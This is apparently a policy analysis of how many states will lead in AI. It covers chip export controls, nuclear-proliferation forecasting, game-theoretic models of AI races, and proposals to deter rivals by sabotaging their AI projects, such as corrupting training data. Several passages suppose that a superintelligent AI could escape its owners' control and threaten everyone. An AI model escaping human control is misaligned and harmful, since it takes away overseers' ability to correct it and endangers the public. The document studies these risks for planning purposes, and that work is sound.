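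Governments concentrate AI power most openly through export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have got round the rules partly by renting chips in other countries. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites IFP estimates that rented chips supply 24 percent of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another 22 percent. A rule of 19 November 2026 requires foreign owners of Nvidia hardware to get an American licence before they lease significant compute to Chinese companies. Those already leasing to them have until February to get a licence or drop the customers. Washington is also increasing the number of export-control officers at its embassies, from eight worldwide in 2025 to a planned twenty by the end of 2026.

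With the same invented figures, China would fall only about six weeks further behind if it lost all its rented compute. Losing the smuggled chips too would bring the total to three months. The true effect could be larger, because rented Nvidia chips are better for training than most Chinese ones. It could also be smaller, because the rule exempts purely commercial work and some owners may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China.

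The controls could even backfire over twenty years. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that they may help Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers more than subsidies ever did. Castellano writes for investors, and Huawei still produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's output. But a planner working on 2045 shouldn't assume that a policy that slows China in 2027 will still do so then.

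States drop off the looser lists when developers become more secretive. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, dozens of countries would keep the models they had but get no new ones. Mergers between American companies would not change the number of states, though an American firm could take a country off the list by buying a foreign laboratory. Nationalisation could matter more, because a government that owned its leading laboratory could keep the best models for itself, and allies that had relied on renting them would lose access.

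Most of the forces that spread AI help states use it, while most of those that concentrate it limit who can build the best models. The most likely result in 2035 is that many more states will run strong models but very few will build them.

### A model of AI sovereignty

Clancy and Naugle try to capture how the forces affect one another, which a list doesn't show. They use a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show which variables push others up or down. The diagram has no equations or numerical forecasts.

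The diagram has three levels. The lowest is the AI cabinet, a housing for servers that needs chips, electricity and cooling water. Data centres hold the cabinets and together supply the nation's total compute. The nation can use this compute to run existing frontier models or to train new ones, which also takes data and skilled workers. Clancy and Naugle's baseline cabinet holds 32 chips and delivers 128 petaFLOPS (128 million billion calculations per second). A country would need about 7,800 such cabinets, or 250,000 chips, to reach one zettaFLOPS, the unit they propose for national power in AI.

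One loop in the diagram is called growth and underinvestment. As AI use grows, some input runs short. The shortage prompts investment, new capacity arrives after a delay, and growth resumes until the next shortage. If the investment doesn't come, demand declines. The scarcest input limits growth. For example, a state with enough chips for 100 data centres, water for 80 and electricity for 60 can run only 60, and buying more chips won't help until it builds power stations, which takes years. Chips, models and workers from abroad can postpone the limit for as long as other countries keep supplying them.

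A second loop is an arms race, in which each state invests more when it sees its rival's AI power grow. Each side can also damage the other's inputs. In March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and it later threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate site there. In the example above, an enemy would do better to attack the electricity supply than the chips.

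The diagram is useful for finding bottlenecks, and for asking what would happen to a country if an ally stopped supplying one input. It can't predict how many powers there will be, because it covers one state and one adversary and gives no sizes or delays. Clancy and Naugle expect AI growth within a country to follow an S-curve, fast at first and then levelling off, but they assume this shape rather than derive it from data. They also leave out gains in training efficiency, one of the main ways a follower could escape a chip shortage. They plan to build a numerical simulation next.

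### The record of nuclear forecasts

Analysts have tried this kind of forecasting before, with nuclear weapons. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine as many as 25 in the 1970s. These figures are totals in the transcript published by The American Presidency Project, though later accounts sometimes report them as numbers of new nuclear states.

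Kennedy drew on a secret memo that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent him a month earlier. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) recounts that the memo named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973. In June the intelligence agencies produced their own estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (CIA, 1963). They also found eight countries that could build nuclear weapons within ten years, but judged that only China had started and that Israel would probably try.

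| Forecast | For the year | Number of nuclear powers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| McNamara, February 1963 | 1973 | up to 12 | 6 |
| Intelligence agencies, June 1963 | 1973 | about 6 (implied) | 6 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | 1995 | up to 32 | 8 |

The actual numbers include Israel, which never declared its weapons, from 1967 and India from its first test in 1974. Beaton's forecast comes from *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a survey of sixty years of forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons. Yusuf finds that the forecasts were mostly far too high, and that independent experts overshot by more than the intelligence agencies did.

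The main error was to treat ability as intent. McNamara could have avoided it by using his own table, which listed how long each country would need to get the bomb and how much it wanted one. Canada could have tested one within a year or two, faster than any other country except China, but its motivation was "very low". Among the countries without the bomb, only China, Israel and Egypt had a motivation above "moderate", and Egypt was more than ten years away. Selecting only the countries with both the motive and the means would have left China and Israel, the two that succeeded by 1973. According to the table, India's low motivation depended on China, which tested a bomb in 1964. India tested one ten years later.

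The intelligence agencies did better because they made this distinction, writing that political and military considerations would probably matter more than wealth or skill. In 1963 they expected no widespread proliferation over the next ten years, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). But in October 1964 they thought India would more likely than not decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years, which was much too early.

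Governments also acted to keep the number of nuclear states down. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) credits international treaties, American promises to defend allies, and harsh penalties for states caught seeking a bomb. Kennedy had qualified his forecast with "unless we are successful", referring to talks on a nuclear test ban, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August. His warning helped to prevent the outcome it described. It's hard to say how much these efforts explain the forecasts' error, since many of the countries on the lists had little wish for a bomb anyway.

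Pelopidas (2011) makes a deeper criticism in *Oracles of proliferation*, which is that American experts shared a view of history in which nuclear weapons naturally spread, so they debated how fast the weapons would spread and rarely whether they would. That would help explain why a 1975 CIA study still saw no hope of preventing proliferation, after thirty years in which most states able to build the weapons had chosen not to.

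Crude extrapolation would have predicted the number of nuclear powers better than Kennedy did, at least for a while, but a trend that holds for ten years can still be badly wrong over sixty. Four states got the bomb in the 18 years from 1945 to 1963, or one every four and a half years. Extending that rate gives nearly seven nuclear powers for 1975, which is about right, and 18 for 2026, which is twice the actual number.

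Forecasters were much better at predicting polarity. Yusuf finds that they correctly expected no other nuclear state to match the two superpowers. Nine states have the bomb, but Russia and the United States still hold nearly nine-tenths of the world's warheads, so the effective number of nuclear powers is about 2.6. If Kennedy's 20 nuclear powers had appeared with small arsenals, the effective number would hardly have changed.

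### Where the comparison with AI holds

A minimal nuclear capability cost far less than a serious one. The 1963 estimate put the cost of a programme for one or two simple bombs a year at $140 million to $180 million up to the first test, while France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear effort, at least two-thirds of it military. Similarly, running an open-weight model costs far less than building a frontier model. Counting everyone with the minimal capability would mislead a planner about AI, as it did about nuclear weapons.

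Alliances may matter in a similar way. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons as long as they trusted American protection. A state that trusts that it will keep its access to American models has less reason to pay for its own, but that trust is weakening in Europe. In December 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, said that the United States and China had each restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year.

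The comparison with nuclear forecasts fails because states have different motives for acquiring AI. The nuclear forecasts were too high mainly because the weapons earn no money and most governments were glad to avoid the expense. AI has paying customers and widespread civilian uses, so few states will choose to go without it. An analyst therefore can't cut today's AI forecasts in half just because Kennedy's nuclear forecast was twice too high.

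The threshold for being a nuclear power also stays fixed, while the AI frontier moves. A state that tested a bomb in 1964 was still a nuclear power in 1994, but a state that matched the best AI in 2024 and then stopped would have fallen behind the frontier within months. The number of frontier AI powers can therefore fall as easily as it rises. AI models, unlike bombs, can also be copied and sent over the internet.

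Controls would be harder to enforce as well. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine this problem in a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear programmes need distinctive plants that inspectors can recognise, but military and civilian AI often run on the same systems. Inspectors checking an AI treaty would have to look into a state's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI. This might make military AI powers easier to identify, but it would do less than the nuclear treaties did to limit their number.

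*Long range subjective probability* (2016) examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The study chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. AI changes faster, so expertise may help less in forecasting how many powers will compete.

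### Three forecasts

The most common forecast is a lasting contest between the United States and China. Kreps and colleagues treat the race to AGI as mainly between these two. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) finds that no middle power can match either of them alone. The best evidence for this forecast is the two countries' combined share of AI compute and notable models.

The United States and China are also forming blocs. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that works on AI supply chains, and China has set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks in the summer of 2026. Belonging to both may get harder, because the State Department says countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they take a substantial part in rival initiatives. The weak point of this two-power forecast is China's share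 of compute, which is closer to a strong middle power's than to that of the United States.

A second group expects, or at least hopes, that more powers will compete. President Macron of France said in December 2026 that Europe could win the race. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that eight large European companies had just pledged joint projects, including computing capacity that the AI developer Mistral and the chip-machine maker ASML will build together. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over 3 billion euros in total, not much more than Chinese customers spent in one quarter on an old family of Nvidia chips.

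South Korea, Japan and India would start from their existing models or chip industries. The Gulf states have money and energy, but they depend on American chips, and Iran has shown that its drones can reach their data centres.

The strongest figure in support of a forecast that many powers will compete is the 18 percent of the world's AI compute that lies outside the United States and China. But it overstates how much the host countries control, because American companies own many of those machines. Pooling the rest is also difficult. Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance's international consortium, has run two trials in which institutions in different countries jointly trained models while each kept its data at home. One trial linked BharatGen with Monash University in Australia. The trials covered four sites and showed that the basic components work, but they were far from training a frontier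 model.

Most coalitions of middle powers have the more modest aim of keeping some influence, which a country could do without becoming a third pole. Twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called jointly for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The group includes Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, lists roles that such countries could keep in the chip supply chain, in testing models and in verifying agreements. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) offers four scenarios rather than a single forecast.

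The third forecast is that a single power will lead, and few analysts commit to it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota use it as a scenario, "hyperpower", in which one actor controls a superintelligence, alongside "hypercompetition", in which two or more do. Mint comes closer to a forecast, arguing that the November rule put the United States in control and that its lead will now widen. The best evidence is the leading American labs' advantage in compute and the chance that American companies will rent the chips Chinese ones have to give up. By the strictest test, the United States is already alone at the frontier, so the forecast is interesting only if it means a lead that nobody can close. The usual argument for such a lead relies on fast self-improvement.

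None of these forecasts covers Russia in much detail, so analysts have to infer its place. Russia has no developer near the frontier, and American rules restrict its access to advanced chips. If the US and China remain the two main competitors, Russia will probably be a junior member of China's bloc, since it was a founding member of China's organisation. If more powers compete, Russia would benefit mainly from open-weight models, which it could run on whatever chips it can get. If the US led alone, Russia would be weak in AI, but its nuclear weapons would still make it dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' volume that even a state with an enormous AI advantage couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

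The most likely outcome for 2035 seems to be two unequal powers, with the United States well ahead. For 2045, it is hard to justify giving any of the three outcomes much more than an even chance, because spending can't keep growing at its recent pace and China has time to build a chip industry.

### What would prove each forecast wrong

The forecast that two powers will keep competing would be wrong if China dropped out or a third power joined. China would have dropped out if its lag, measured by the same test over time, grew to several years and stayed there. A third power, such as France or South Korea, would need to train models within a few months of the frontier more than once, on chips that neither Washington nor Beijing could cut off.

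Competition among many powers is unlikely if the cost of developing frontier AI keeps rising into the 2030s while middle powers spend a few billion euros at a time. It would also fail to develop if the United States and China made other countries choose a side and most of them did, or if joint training never got past small trials. More national models would not change this, because they show only that states can use and adapt AI.

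The forecast of a single leader would be wrong if China's lag stayed near its recent average despite the chip shortage, or if China produced competitive chips at scale. It might also be wrong if Washington resumed chip sales to China.

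## Modelling how rival AI powers behave

The number of AI powers affects how dangerous their rivalry is. A government with one serious rival can watch it closely and needs only one other signature on an agreement. Among five powers there are ten relationships, any of which could go wrong. Political scientists disagreed about whether more powers make the world safer long before anyone asked the question about AI.

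### Two powers or many: the older dispute

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that two great powers are safer than several. Each knows whom to fear and has to respond to the other because nobody else can. They also depend less on their allies. In 1914 Germany felt it couldn't risk losing Austria-Hungary, so an Austrian quarrel with Serbia helped to pull it into a world war. The Soviet Union remained a superpower after losing China as an ally around 1960. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz added that two powers tend to overreact, which does less harm than the miscalculation that tends to occur among several.

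Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer took the other side in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), arguing that a rigid two-power system is more dangerous than a system of many powers. Governments have limited attention. Two powers can give each other all of it, but each of five can give each rival only a quarter on average, and Deutsch and Singer thought a quarrel needs some minimum share of attention before it escalates. They also expected arms races to be slower among many powers, because a state needs to respond only to the part of a rival's build-up that seems aimed at it. They held this view even though they accepted that a system of many powers tends to lose members over time.

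History can't settle the dispute because the modern world has had only one long bipolar period, and nuclear weapons existed for nearly all of it. Those weapons may explain the peace better than the number of powers does.

Neither argument applies easily to AI. The powers in Waltz's argument can monitor each other because tanks and missiles are easy to count, while estimates of how far China lags in AI depend on the test used. The powers in Deutsch and Singer's argument can ignore weapons meant for someone else, but in a race to be first, each competitor's progress worsens the position of all the others. All three scholars were also thinking about wars that governments start, whereas AI rivalry could cause an accident that no government wanted.

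### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of accident. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

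A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, which measures how bad a team thinks it is to lose. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss:

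s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero once μ reaches e × n. With e and μ both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Enmity | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
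|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Their own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Each extra team raises the risk in every row, but by less than the one before. In the top row, a third team raises it from 50 to 67 percent, and a fifth only from 75 to 80. Making losing half as bad for a team lowers the risk in every case. The risk falls more with two teams than with five, except when teams know only their own capability, where it falls by 11 points for both. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar finding from a more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more developers moves resources towards speed.

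Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, a leader that is ahead of the second team by Δ sets its safety at Δ/e, taking just enough risk to make the second team give up trying to overtake it. A leader with a narrower lead therefore takes more risk.

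Extra teams reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners. With e = 1 and μ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five, because only weak teams cut corners and the strongest of five is rarely weak.

Planners shouldn't use the percentages as forecasts. The model also gives every team the same chance of being the strongest, but states' chances are far from equal. When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two matters, so a middle power that trails both adds no danger. In this model, the more likely a third power is to take first or second place, the more dangerous it is.

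### When a state would choose to pause

Armstrong and colleagues' teams never think a disaster is worse than losing to the team they hate most. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this limit. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that pauses is completely safe if it wins, while one that races has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be greater than 1. A state's expected payoff is

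P × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − P) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where P is its chance of winning, s is its own safety level and r is its rival's. Both safety levels are 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race.

Suppose two equal states are in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with fairly little uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one races, the racing state's chance of winning rises to 82 percent. When C is 1.6, its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.6), which is also about 0.5. So if its rival pauses, a state does better to pause when C is above 1.6. If its rival races, pausing is better only when C is above 8.9.

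These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "strategic worlds":

- **Preemption:** both states race, because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. Equal states are here when C is below 1.6.
- **Trust:** each state will pause if it expects the other to, and will race otherwise. Equal states are here when C is between 1.6 and 8.9.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause without needing to trust each other.
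- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The Subversion world needs a leader, so equal states can't be in it. In the model's units, racing is worth 0.15 of capability. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, Subversion covers values of C from about 1.4 to 3.6, and above 3.6 both states pause. A clear lead therefore makes a pause harder to start but removes the need for trust. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support for the laggard's behaviour. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, though governments may not behave like players in a simple game.

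A moratorium is easier to sustain if winning matters less or the technology is more uncertain. With W at 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide the race.

A government that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would surely put C above 1.6, and perhaps above 8.9. The result depends more on the assumed 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A government that expected the same gain in speed from racing but put the risk at 1 percent would agree to match a rival's pause only if C were at least about 38. So two governments that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be could still disagree about a moratorium.

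Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than most people assume, citing public polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new government safety institutes. This evidence is fairly weak. A government gives up far less by setting up an institute than by agreeing to a pause, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the American executive order they also cite. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model doesn't depend on any of this.

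### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects rather than voluntarily restrain themselves. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. They argue that a rival that builds superintelligence will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Either outcome gives a threatened state good reason to disable the project first. Since every state can work this out, none should expect to finish such a project undisturbed.

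A state could start by spying on a rival's AI project, then pay an insider to corrupt the training data or have hackers make the chips fail more often, so that the model's poor performance looks accidental. After that it could openly attack the cooling systems or a nearby power plant, then fire missiles at the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defence is impractical. Building a giant data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

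This can keep the peace only if states detect dangerous projects, make believable threats and stop violence from spreading. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to help detection, perhaps by AI systems that would read a rival's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. To make threats believable, they want states to build up their ability to mount cyberattacks on AI projects and to make it widely known that they are willing to use it. To limit escalation, states would agree in advance on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and leave ordinary consumer services alone.

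The most common objection is that MAIM has no clear red line. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while an AI project becomes dangerous gradually. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the proposal in its current form does not meet the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the line is fully autonomous AI research, and that vague lines can also deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that threshold lies.

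That answer is only partly convincing, because AI's share of the research at leading laboratories is growing gradually, and there may be no visible point at which AI starts doing all of it. A rival could move towards the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

A second group of critics, led by Iskander Rehman at RAND, asks why the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions to rivals. This seems right, but it changes the claim, because MAIM would then work mostly by delaying projects rather than by persuading states not to start them.

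Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of war between nuclear powers comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it. The threat of sabotage depends heavily on whether its quieter forms keep working. If developers learned to keep out hackers and corrupt insiders, that threat would rest mainly on missiles, which few governments would fire at a nuclear-armed rival.

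In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States leading and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if America alone gets superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. That makes the chance of all three about 25 percent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and he notes that China's willingness to attack depends partly on how it expects Washington to respond. They are still useful because readers who disagree can see which estimate they would change.

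### Would it survive a third or fourth power?

Almost all of the published argument is about two powers, the United States and China. Delaney says that the same logic applies to any pair of powers, and that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because Russia can't compete.

MAIM might restrain the leader more strongly as the number of rival powers grows. If each rival independently has a 30 percent chance of attacking a dangerous project, having three rivals rather than one raises the risk of attack from 30 to 66 percent.

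It would probably be less stable as a standoff, though. The word "mutual" implies that each side has a project to lose. A state with no serious AI programme can attack without fearing the same in return, so the victim would have to threaten something else, such as the attacker's power grid or armed forces. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that countries with weak programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' models.

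Extra powers also make it harder to know who sabotaged a project. If a training run in Texas fails mysteriously and only China had a motive, Washington knows which government to contact. With four possible culprits, it might retaliate against the wrong one, or one rival might stage an attack to set two others against each other. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the risk of losing a project is a deterrent no matter who would attack it. That is true, but limiting escalation does require the victim to know who attacked, so Waltz's worry about miscalculation among several powers applies here.

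### Is racing in a state's own interest?

Those who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that rational governments know this. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing self-defeating. If the advantage is that large, rivals have reason to attack before the project succeeds. An AI able to defeat every army would also be a disaster for its owner if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which is hard to reconcile with democracy.

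Secrecy doesn't solve this problem for the leader. Rivals will copy the work and shrink the lead if their spies can get in, and will have more reason to use force if the spies can't.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing and rejects that model, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

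In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint pays when

10p > 2p + 1(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above one in nine. Verification could therefore be poor and still be good enough. The result is sensitive to the 2, however. If racing alone were worth 9.5, p would have to be above two thirds, and above 10 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The real disagreement is about whether a state could race alone and come out well.

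The same example shows why the number of powers matters. Suppose an agreement fails if any member breaks it. With three powers, each would need to believe that any given partner has more than a one-third chance of complying, and with four the threshold rises to 48 percent. That is still achievable, but the room for suspicion shrinks quickly as more powers join.

Katzke and Futerman accept that states can't control AI in general, but they are optimistic about verification because they think a superintelligence project would stand out. It would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. By late 2026 it looks doubtful that such a project would stand out. The companies nearest the frontier sell their models to the public, so a very large data centre is not in itself evidence of anything unusual.

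*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also gives three reasons against racing: the United States might lose, it might provoke a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether. Rendall and colleagues assume less about governments, though, because they doubt that leaders fully understand superintelligence and expect many to dismiss it as science fiction. That would make preventive war less likely than Katzke and Futerman suggest, but it would also make governments careless about losing control.

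Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing at all. They argue that its public behaviour doesn't look like a sprint to superintelligence, and that much of the talk of a race comes from American companies that benefit from it. They add that Washington's loosening of chip export controls suggests the United States isn't consistently racing either. The evidence is mixed. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and the United States tightened its rules on leasing chips to Chinese companies a month after Rendall and colleagues' paper.

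If they are right, the race models could do harm by leading governments to expect a race. Rendall and colleagues would rather see states share safety research, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that stop unauthorised people from firing nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too.

### Speed, secrecy and nuclear weapons

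The volume on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND produced with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, includes opposing views on whether speed makes the race more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. On this view, a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners.

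Kreps seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues because they describe different dangers. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals raises the risk, since a state that knows its rival is close behind may take more risks in the laboratory. Kreps worries that a state that doesn't know how close its rival is may take more risks with its armed forces. Planners who ask for more transparency should say which danger they are trying to prevent.

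James Fearon's chapter disputes the assumption behind MAIM and *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence could neutralise nuclear weapons. A surprise attack on an enemy's whole arsenal would have to work the first time, without a realistic rehearsal, against a defender who can use decoys, move launchers at random and keep command systems off the internet. Fearon worries more about AGI helping small groups make biological or chemical weapons. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. Fearon's argument looks strong for the next decade or so, but it gets weaker, and impossible to check, as AI moves further beyond human ability.

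According to Karl Mueller's chapter, a state can try to prevent attacks on its AI projects by protecting its data centres, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals by sharing information or technology. The first option conflicts with MAIM. Under MAIM, states should leave their data centres unprotected, because rivals would see protection as a sign of a secret bid for dominance. A ministry can't follow both pieces of advice, so it has to decide whether it is more worried about being attacked or about a rival that nobody can stop.

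### Companies, politics and mistaken beliefs

Most of these models treat a country as one player with one set of goals, but in the United States, private companies decide how fast to develop AI and how much safety to give up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies as the players. Each can speed up or slow down development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once either company's model gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

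In the model, the companies race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high, without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Suppose two evenly matched companies' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced and by 5 percent if both kept to the pace of safety research. Both do better at the slower pace once racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 5 percent a year. Society would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk, but the companies in the model count only their own lost profits.

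Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy makes the race safer, but the teams choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other, so their result is the better guide to a rivalry that lasts for years, although their model also has only two players.

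Domestic politics can change what a government wants from one election to the next. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents work on a four-year cycle, so a pause that would bring benefits in ten years may be against the interests of the president who has to announce it. Leaders may also gain personally from the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman consider a danger to the state.

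Mistaken beliefs may matter most. Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong, so a state might attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never coming. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state's disagreement about the harm of a catastrophe can be enough to prevent a pause. Suppose two equal states face the same risk, but one rates the harm at 5 and the other at 1. The second state races whatever the first does. The first would have liked to pause, but it would hold back alone only if it rated the harm at 8.9 or more, so it races too.

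## Estimating whether AI research can speed itself up

Leaders who fear a rival's breakthrough need a way to judge whether one is plausible. Fast self-improvement depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than harder problems slow it down. Nobody can say with confidence whether it does, but most of the argument is about the value of a single number, and analysts can work out what different values would mean.

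### The loop inside a laboratory

A researcher tests an idea for a new model, such as a better way to choose the training text, by training one small model with the change and one without it, then comparing them. Most ideas fail. The laboratory combines the ones that work in a large training run that occupies its chips for months, then trains the resulting model further on tasks such as programming. The finished model then helps with the next round of research.

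AI now does most of the coding. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing about eight times as many lines of code as before, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa suggested some reasons why it would. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. It also speeds up the writing of low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered with before, which may be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code.

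People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20 percent. It began a second experiment in August 2025, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so METR considers the new results unreliable. In a survey METR published in May 2026, participants typically reported that AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment.

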